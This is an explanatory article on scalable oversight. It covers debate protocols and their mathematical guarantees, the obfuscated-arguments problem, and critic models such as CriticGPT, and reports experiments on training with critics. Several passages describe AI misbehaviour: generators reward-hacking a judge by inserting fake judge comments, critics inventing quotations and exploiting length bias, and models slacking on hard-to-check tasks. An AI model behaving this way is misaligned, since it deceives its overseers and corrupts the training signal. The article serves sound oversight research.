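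The test used 620 cases from sets of very difficult exam questions. In each case, exactly one of the two models started with the right answer. The judges were weaker models that saw the same questions.

| How the judge decided | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without help | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After two separate opinions | 57.0% |
| After disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

On average, these judges did no better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin to choose between the two models' answers, so the debates did not help them tell which side was right. They did better when they read the two opinions without any exchange between the models.

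Disagreement resolution got better answers than debate, but the judge contributed almost nothing to them. When the two advisers agreed, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always following the better adviser in each pair would have given 64.6% accuracy. Jiang and colleagues assume the advisers are honest, and if both give the same wrong answer, nothing alerts the judge. The method may be a good way to get an answer from two trustworthy models, but it doesn't give the judge independent grounds for accepting it. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better.

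These exam questions are closer to Joel's problem than a hidden story is, because the judge could see the whole question but lacked the skill to answer it. Debate didn't help on average here, and it didn't help the hurried readers in Parrish and colleagues' study either. It helped most clearly when debaters supplied facts that the judge could not otherwise get. The evidence therefore shows that debate can reduce the information asymmetry, but it hasn't yet shown that debate can overcome the complexity barrier, as it was meant to.

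Marta could reasonably try a debate in which two models read the loan file and argue over the refusal, quoting lines that the bank's software confirms are genuine. She would still have to trust that the model arguing against the refusal would find the line that proved it wrong, if it was wrong.

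## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Debate depends on the honest side finding the flaw in the other side's case. Debaters with unlimited computing power could always find it, but real debaters can't always. Early tests with people showed that a dishonest debater could exploit this by building false arguments whose error nobody could locate. Researchers have since designed rules to stop such arguments, but the rules also exclude some true ones.

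### What perfect debaters could prove to a quick judge

Irving and colleagues worked out which problems debate could settle if both debaters always made the best possible move. Their judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, the standard of speed used to define P and NP. It can settle problems in P without help, and those in NP by checking an answer supplied by a model. Further turns, in which one debater objects and the other replies, can allow the judge to settle more problems.

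If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question's size, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a version of Go with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it contains much more.

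For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Under the rules, she must split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob challenges one half, Alice splits that half, and they continue until they reach a single number.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
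| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's counts add up, notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner. If Alice's total for a range is wrong, at least one of the two counts that make it up is also wrong, so Bob always has something to challenge. If she had told the truth throughout, every challenge would have led to a number she was right about. Each extra split doubles the size of the range that can be checked, so 40 splits cover about a trillion numbers.

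The judge may not need to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to one inference: free functors are the left adjoints of forgetful functors, forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, and so free functors are unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about the example, and leave open whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't know.

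The judge also has to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues worked out how many bits of the debate and the question a judge has to read, a bit being a single 0 or 1. In their method, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to a step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which step Bob means, then the step's result and its two inputs. Each bit of Bob's message halves the number of steps he could mean, so for a computation with *s* steps the judge reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

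Alice can do the same for the calculation the judge would have made at the end of an ordinary debate. The judge can then settle any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put this at around 20 bits for a question a million bits long, however complex the problem. But that is the minimum for a question of that length whose answer depends on every bit. If the judge's calculation would have taken a trillion steps, their formula gives 43 bits, which is still very few.

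Both results assume that the debaters can compute anything. Bob had to count the primes himself to know which half of the range Alice had miscounted. He can do that for numbers below 16, but not for numbers with hundreds of digits.

### Physics debates between people

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI was studying how non-experts could get correct answers from experts (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*). The team had people debate physics problems before hired judges. It chose judges who reasoned carefully but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they would need the debaters' help.

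Dishonest debaters found many ways to cheat, and the team could stop most of them by changing the rules. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant. To prevent this, the team introduced cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater from the moment of the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since. People can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point could answer instead.

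But in *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a trick they could not stop, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion, with an error in only one or a few steps. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, so there must be an error, but doesn't know where it is.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors, but nobody knows a quick way to find them. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She splits the range where its smaller factor could lie into two halves and says that neither contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without knowing where the factor is. If he guesses, and keeps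 guessing as Alice splits the range further, he will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, and lose.

Bob could say there must be an error somewhere, but Alice could say the same about his proof that the test is reliable. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would fool a judge, because searching for factors looks very different from proving that a test works. They were more worried that a debater could build an obfuscated argument for almost any conclusion.

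Suppose Alice has to defend the false claim that a bridge is safe. She takes a sealed envelope with a coin in it and claims, first, that the coin shows heads and, second, that if it does, the bridge is safe. If the coin shows tails, the first claim is false and the second counts as true, because in logic an "if" statement is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. If the coin shows heads, only the second claim is false. Either way, exactly one claim is false, and Bob can't tell which.

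Alice can now split both claims the same way with new coins, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims. As far as Bob can tell, each has a 99.9% chance of being true.

Nobody would be fooled by coins in envelopes, so a skilled debater replaces them with statements about the subject. For each statement, the skilled debater chooses a sub-claim that an honest debater might plausibly make, and that has about a 50% chance of being true if the skilled debater's answer is wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported that they could do this for all the physics questions they had been studying.

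A judge can't distrust arguments just for being long, because honest ones were long too. One honest argument had around 30 steps with less than half of it written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on its final steps, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

This evidence consists of worked examples, and the write-up gives no success rates. A commenter asked whether other physicists had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The commenter also suggested that the honest side could start a new debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. That might work if the expert could explain the suspicion. But an expert who has solved many physics problems may only have a feeling that a particular setup will get messy, and a layperson can't check that feeling.

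The problem also undermines the PSPACE result. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions in MA, a class close to NP. MA contains problems whose answers a computer can check quickly if it may use randomness and make occasional mistakes. This would limit debate to arguments that the debaters could check in full, but an expert is often justified in being 90% sure of something without being able to write out such an argument.

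### Writing out every step

Another commenter proposed that each side write out its whole argument before the debate, so the opponent could search it for errors. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved what such a rule can achieve.

Alice writes out every step of her argument in a form a person could check. Bob goes through the steps, predicts what a person would say about each, and points to one he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step. Alice can no longer get away with her claim about RSA-2048, because she would have to write out a separate check for every possible factor, and no computer could finish the list.

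The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to carry out the argument, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with the argument's length. For example, if a model drafted a long contract, a person would need to judge only a small, fixed number of sentences.

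People often disagree about a step, so the protocol also has a version for uncertain judgments. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn, and must exclude those with clear methodological flaws. She excludes one and states that 75% of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study. Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

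Alice might still cheat by choosing whichever verdict suited her and saying that some people would give it. Irving and colleagues noticed a similar problem in 2018 and left it open. The 2023 protocol solves it by having each debater supply a random number. The two numbers decide the verdict, with a 75% chance of "flawed" in this case, so neither debater can control it.

This version works well only if small changes in people's judgments have a limited effect on the conclusion. Let *K* be the most percentage points the conclusion's probability can move when every judgment's probability moves by one point. The number of human judgments needed is proportional to *K*². It is constant for a given *K* but can be enormous. Even when *K* is 1, the protocol as printed needs about 20 million ratings to measure raters' opinion of the disputed step to within a sixth of a percentage point. Researchers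 seldom try to keep such numbers small in proofs of this kind, and a computer-checked version of this one uses different constants, so a practical version might need far fewer ratings.

The larger burden is writing out the argument. A model that submitted a change to a program would have to document why every piece of the code worked, including the pieces nobody doubted. Debate was attractive partly because it seemed likely to avoid this. Some conclusions may also have no written argument short enough for a person to check, and the theorem doesn't cover those.

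People judge steps only during the models' training. Afterwards, the two models still debate, but the user accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. The user is then trusting that Bob has learned to find errors and will report them.

### Letting Bob admit that he doesn't know

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) announced a protocol that returns to splitting claims step by step but no longer requires Bob to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. She earns a reward only if she gets the direction right, and the reward is proportional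 to Bob's error.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Under the original rules, Bob had to choose one, and nine times out of ten he would choose wrongly. Under the new rules, he can say that one of the ten is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one that is true, Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she uses the same trick at the next level, his estimate is off by about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an error that she can't locate either.

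A dishonest Bob can exploit this. Suppose Alice's conclusion is true and depends on 100 true sub-claims. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 99% chance of being true. His account implies that Alice's conclusion is certainly false, although each of his estimates is off by only one percentage point. Alice therefore gains very little by challenging any one of them, even though she is right.

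Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. A split is stable with parameter ρ if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. In the example with 100 sub-claims, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be false. A conclusion that rests on many independent pieces of evidence can have a much lower ρ. The guarantee also requires Alice to know the answer to every sub-claim she uses.

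If the only practical way to split a true claim into subclaims is unstable, Alice loses even when both debaters know she is right. The rules provide no way to distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one, so both lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. An honest Bob can still beat false arguments, on average, whether or not they are stable.

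Their theorem guarantees that Bob won't need much more computing power than Alice only if each claim is split into a few sub-claims. The bound on his work contains the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split, and this factor is about ten billion for a ten-way split. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so it does not ensure the right result on any particular one. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so the proof also requires her to commit to a strategy before he chooses his.

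A mistake in the 2025 version's definition of stability invalidated the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found the mistake and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

### Rejecting arguments that a few errors could overturn

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in October 2026, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). After a split, if Bob shows that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in her sub-claims, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random and the debate continues on that.

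Suppose there are 99 papers on a question, and everyone has agreed to believe a claim if a majority of the papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17. If Bob checks one of her 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a mistake. Eleven such checks would find one about 96% of the time. The odds would be about the same with 9,900 papers, as long as Alice cited two-thirds of them.

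Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single bad paper among the 50 would overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so the rules let him reject the argument.

To measure sensitivity in general, Bob gives every sub-claim a weight. If reversing Alice's answers to a set of sub-claims would change the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. Bob chooses weights that satisfy this condition with the smallest possible total, and that total is again called ρ. This quantity, known as fractional block sensitivity, measures the same thing as stability in prover-estimator debate.

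When Alice cites 66 papers, at least 17 reversals are needed to eliminate the majority, so each cited paper gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. When she cites 50, one reversal is enough, so each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50.

Bob picks sub-claims with probabilities proportional to their weights, which add up to ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would change it, so the weights of those answers must add up to at least 1. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. He needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the answers, not which ones are wrong, so Alice gains nothing by splitting her claim into parts he can't judge.

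If the rules set the limit for ρ at 4, Alice has to cite at least 66 of the 99 papers. If 55 papers support a claim, it is true by the agreed standard, but she could not win a debate about it by counting papers. Raising the limit to 10 would let her win, but each split would then guarantee Bob only a one-in-ten chance of catching a false claim.

Such chances multiply when an argument has several levels. Whether a paper is correct may depend on its data, its statistics and earlier work, and Alice may have to split each of those questions again. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of following the false claim at each level, he reaches a false end point after three levels 1 time in 64. If each split has 99 parts, three levels produce 970,299 end points.

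| Levels | Chance of exposing a false claim in one debate | Debates needed to expose it 95% of the time | End points with 99-way splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 11 | 99 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 47 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 191 | 970,299 |
| 4 | 1 in 256 | 766 | 96,059,601 |

Each debate ends with one human judgment, so 191 judgments can replace nearly a million. If Alice could use splits as sensitive as 50 out of 99 at all three levels, the chance of exposing her in one debate could fall to 1 in 125,000.

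Li and colleagues also improve on the guarantees of prover-estimator debate. Their protocol works for each individual question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. That should make training easier, because neither model has to adapt its strategy to the other's.

They then prove that no protocol can do much better without knowing more about human judgment than the answers people give. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and there are *d* levels, a method that is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ*^d* answers. With a sensitivity of 4, three levels and 95% reliability, it needs at least 58 answers, including Bob's predictions of what people would say. Doubly-efficient debate can work with a single answer from a person, but Bob would have to work through all 970,299 end points himself.

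### When the judge is wrong

All these proofs model human judgment as an oracle, whose answers to every question are correct by definition. In some versions the answers vary at random, but the typical answer still counts as correct.

Even a small rate of human error can cause an honest Alice's claim to be rejected. Under the October 2026 rules, a single loss is enough to reject her claim because, in theory, an honest Alice wins every debate. But if the judge misjudges 2% of end points, she will lose at least one of 191 debates 98% of the time. Random checks of a long argument had the same problem. Asking several people about each end point would help if their mistakes were independent.

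Irving points out that systematic bias, where everyone makes the same mistake, can defeat debate whatever the protocol, because at best debate reproduces the conclusion that people would have reached if they had checked everything themselves. His example is safety research done by AI systems, which many organisations plan to supervise with methods like these. People like to believe that a new safety scheme will work, and if the judges share that optimism, even perfect debaters will lead them to approve bad schemes. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras listed judges who are wrong about some questions as an open problem, and the newer protocols don't solve it.

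Researchers also don't know how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more hopeful about science and law, where a conclusion often rests on many pieces of evidence and would still hold without a few of them. Neither view is based on a survey of real arguments.

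Mathematical proofs are a clear exception. Every step of a typical proof has to be right, so a proof with 1,000 steps has a sensitivity of 1,000, and Bob could reject it under any reasonable limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters write such steps as formal proofs for a computer to check, and use debate only for claims that depend on human judgment.

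## Critic models that help a weaker judge

A critic is a model that looks for flaws in another model's output and reports them to a judge. Unlike a debater, it doesn't have to defend an answer of its own. It can help only if confirming a reported flaw is easier for the judge than finding one, and researchers have long disagreed about whether judging work is easier than producing it.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

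In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that judging work is easier than producing it in most fields. He hoped that AI systems could soon do most alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, while people checked the results. One of his examples was NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and four reviewers might spend a total of 12 hours judging it. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

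That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same ones. Two committees can also agree on a decision that is wrong.

Leike also listed exceptions, where work is harder to check than to produce. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given signature is yours. Work designed to deceive is especially hard to judge. For example, a malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If code might be too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the malicious part.

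The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks judging is hard much more often than this. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth expects that close research on an ordinary household product, such as a keyboard, refrigerator or carpet, would usually reveal a flaw that the buyer had overlooked and would have paid to avoid. Companies have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. Wentworth argues that people who delegate alignment research to AI would have the same trouble, because they don't know what to look for. This is an impression rather than a count of faulty goods, and one commenter had the opposite impression, that a closer look at popular products mostly reveals clever features.

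Leike, Wentworth and Paul Christiano, who co-invented debate, had already argued about this in 2022, in the comments on Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Wentworth objected that selecting research proposals that impress a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. Another commenter gave an example with invented numbers, in which 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals look promising but only 2¹⁰⁰ are correct, so a promising proposal picked at random is almost certainly wrong.

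Christiano replied that the same argument would count against nearly everything human researchers write. Wentworth answered that people can inspect their own thinking and show it to others, whereas an AI could more easily fake a readable line of thought. Christiano conceded that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short, but expected the reverse in a long review where well-informed critics point out flaws. Leike also doubted that unaided people could reject every bad proposal, and was more hopeful about people with AI assistance.

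A critic model can help a weaker judge by pointing out flaws for the judge to confirm. Showing that a large program has no security holes is very hard, but once someone points to a hole, another programmer can usually confirm it. A critic that finds nothing helps the judge much less, because the program may be sound or the critic may have missed a hole.

### Early critics and their false alarms

Saunders and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained a model to criticize summaries. With its help, people found 50% more flaws than they would have alone, according to Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Leike found this effect surprisingly strong, because the task wasn't hard for people and the model was no better at it than they were. The team also compared the flaws a model could detect with those it reported when asked for a critique. The gap between the two was small, but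 it didn't shrink as models got larger.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to criticize code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into code, then rated critiques of it from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether the critique caught the planted bug, missed any clear and severe problem, or invented bugs or complained about trivial ones. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, they preferred the model-written critique 63% of the time.

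A critic that writes a long critique covering many points is more likely to catch the real bug, but it also tends to raise more false alarms. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so the reviewers were filtering out some of its errors.

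False alarms matter because somebody has to check them. Suppose 10 of 100 changes to a program contain a bug. If a critic flags eight of the buggy changes and 40 of the bug-free ones, five out of six of its alarms are false, and a busy programmer may stop reading them. A more cautious critic that flags six buggy changes and four bug-free ones misses two more bugs, but six of its ten alarms are correct.

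*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic model that OpenAI built for daily code review because AI systems were producing more code than people could check thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the critic reviewed every proposed code change inside OpenAI and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. It worked much better when it could read the whole code base instead of only the changed lines. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025).

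Other companies have built critics to save time. Programmers at the internet company Cloudflare typically waited hours for a colleague's first review of their code, according to the company's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). Cloudflare now runs its own AI reviewer.

OpenAI's figures suggest that programmers find many of the comments useful, but the figures don't show how many bugs the reviewer misses, because real code doesn't come with a list of its bugs. Trębacz also warned that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to game its checks. OpenAI uses the same model to write code and to review it, so the model may miss its own mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises a similar concern about AI research, since models that share weights and training data may make more closely related errors than separate people would.

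### Training with a critic in the room

Developers can also use a critic during training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model replaces the human raters used in RLHF and judges far more answers than people could read. The model being trained can learn to exploit this judge's mistakes, much as Wen and colleagues' models came to mislead human raters.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. The study, published by Google DeepMind in August 2026, used competition-style maths problems. The judge could see the whole problem, so it faced a complexity barrier, and under those conditions earlier tests of debate had given mixed results. Each round of training worked as follows:

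1. A generator writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. A critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. Training makes high-reward solutions and critiques more likely, while the judge stays the same.

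One model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, served as both generator and critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The generator began slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure results, since a developer with an answer key wouldn't need a judge.

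They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. If TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that it rejects, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

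Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts 60 of the correct answers and 10 of the 30 wrong ones is right 80% of the time and has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.52. If it starts accepting almost everything, with 68 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones, it is still right 71% of the time, but its MCC falls to 0.15. A low MCC can therefore reveal that a judge barely distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, even when most answers are correct.

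Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training, and the generator's accuracy peaked and then declined even as its reward kept rising. Adding a critic sustained the MCC for much longer and kept accuracy near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by only about two percentage points, closing 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that the accuracy lasted. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training then.

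The generator that trained without a critic learned crude tricks, such as inserting comments into its solutions that posed as the judge's own remarks. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The generator that trained with a critic didn't learn these tricks, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

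Part of the difference may come from slower training. To keep the two-player game stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) to a quarter. Only half of the training examples taught the generator to solve problems. A generator that changes more slowly will take longer to learn to fool a judge. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so the lower learning rate was never tested without a critic.

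A second experiment gives better evidence that the exchange itself helps. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. It was least reliable without a critic, more reliable with one, and most reliable when the generator could also answer the critique. Slower training is less likely to explain the benefit of the reply, since the critic was present either way. With the reply, the weakened judge trained a generator almost as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a single critique.

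Two simpler remedies failed. One made the generator write its solution in short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in ordinary training. The other had the judge choose between two solutions, and the generator learned to exploit this comparison even sooner. Using critics that were not trained alongside the generator was also no better than using no critic.

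### Why the critic had to be brief

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Accuracy then collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that if the judge rejects nearly everything, correct and wrong solutions earn about the same reward, so the reward does little to steer the generator towards correct ones.

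The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its critique to the finished solution, while the generator has to prepare for every possible critique in advance. Kenton and colleagues offset this advantage by penalizing critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. At 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but the generator's accuracy remained stable. The drawback of the limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain to a weaker judge.

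One version of the instructions told the critic to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. The critic often conceded that a solution was correct early in training, but it rarely did by the end because conceding earned no reward. It behaved the same way whether its instructions asked for honesty or for the strongest possible attack. It often invented quotations from the solution when it faced the weakened judge.

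Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some dishonesty from the critic because developers discard it after training and keep only the generator. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. In their view, a dishonest critique does no harm if it still pushes the generator towards correct answers. But the user gets an answer without a critique and has to trust that the training worked. In this plan, people write the rules of the debate and audit the results, but don't judge the answers themselves.

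The researchers also told the generator to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training with rewards restored its accuracy to about the usual peak. This is a mild test, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that had learned to pursue a bad goal might be harder to correct than one that had only been told to give wrong answers.

In another experiment, the team trained a critic using the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic could learn what the judge needed to know, but had trouble passing it on. The rules may have made this harder by requiring the judge to rule on the final answer. A judge who sees a flaw in the reasoning still has to work out whether the answer is wrong, which may require solving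 the problem.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with less reassuring results. Their generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to criticize every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In a longer version of the game, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then harshly criticized it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues point out that this experiment used easier problems, most of which the model could solve before training, and limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens.

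The two teams agree on more than their headline results suggest. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. Wells and colleagues' generator kept improving even as the judge got worse, so training with a critic can improve a model without producing a trustworthy judge.

### When the judge should listen

A critic may also help a judge assess answers from a model that has already finished training, if the judge knows how to use the criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested this with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a critic from the same model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then labelled the answer right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the stronger model argued for its answer without a critic.

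The metric was macro-F1, which averages a judge's score on identifying correct answers with its score on identifying wrong ones, so a judge that accepts every answer scores badly.

| Task | Stronger model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
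| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The critic helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct answers as before. Reducing false acceptances is more useful for training than reducing false rejections, because a false acceptance rewards an error, while a false rejection only withholds a reward.

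A critic can be much better than its judge at solving problems and still not help. Qwen3.5-35B solved 13 percentage points more problems than its judge, but its criticism didn't help, while Qwen3.5-122B led its judge by only nine points and helped a great deal. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge has to check what the critic says. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also checked much less once a critic joined in, and summarized its objections as if they were testimony.

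Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, so they treat this as a hypothesis, though a well-supported one. They can't fully separate it from general ability, because the most capable pairings were also the ones that benefited. They suggest testing both conditions before relying on a critic. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a single critique provided most of the benefit with less computation. Kenton and colleagues found that a reply helped a weakened judge, but they studied the effect of replies during training, so the two results don't conflict.

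### As the gap widens

More capable models make oversight easier in one way and harder in another. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics, but their answers were also harder to criticize. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) estimated the overall effect by having models of different strengths play four games: debate, a war game, a search for malicious code, and Mafia, a party game in which some players conceal their role.

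They rated the players with Elo scores, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about ten games in 11. They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would work, in which each trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. For a total gap of 400 points, the best chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other games. As Elasky and colleagues note, debate did best for a given gap. Success still became rarer in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

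These rates come from games with clear winners, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts for real systems. But they are evidence against the idea that stronger critics will automatically make up for stronger generators. Even in the most favourable game, oversight failed nearly half the time at a skill gap chess players would consider large but not extraordinary.

### Work with no answer key

In maths and programming, researchers can check afterwards whether the judge was right. They can't do this in much other research, including the alignment research that Leike hoped to hand over to AI. In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the company had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", despite devoting much of its 2025 oversight research to them. Leike's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks with available labels don't benefit from careful reasoning,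 so methods that improve reasoning don't help much with them.

Poor grading may also affect how hard models try. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that seem to make almost no effort on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. This is one observer's impression, but we would expect such behavior if training rewarded the appearance of success.

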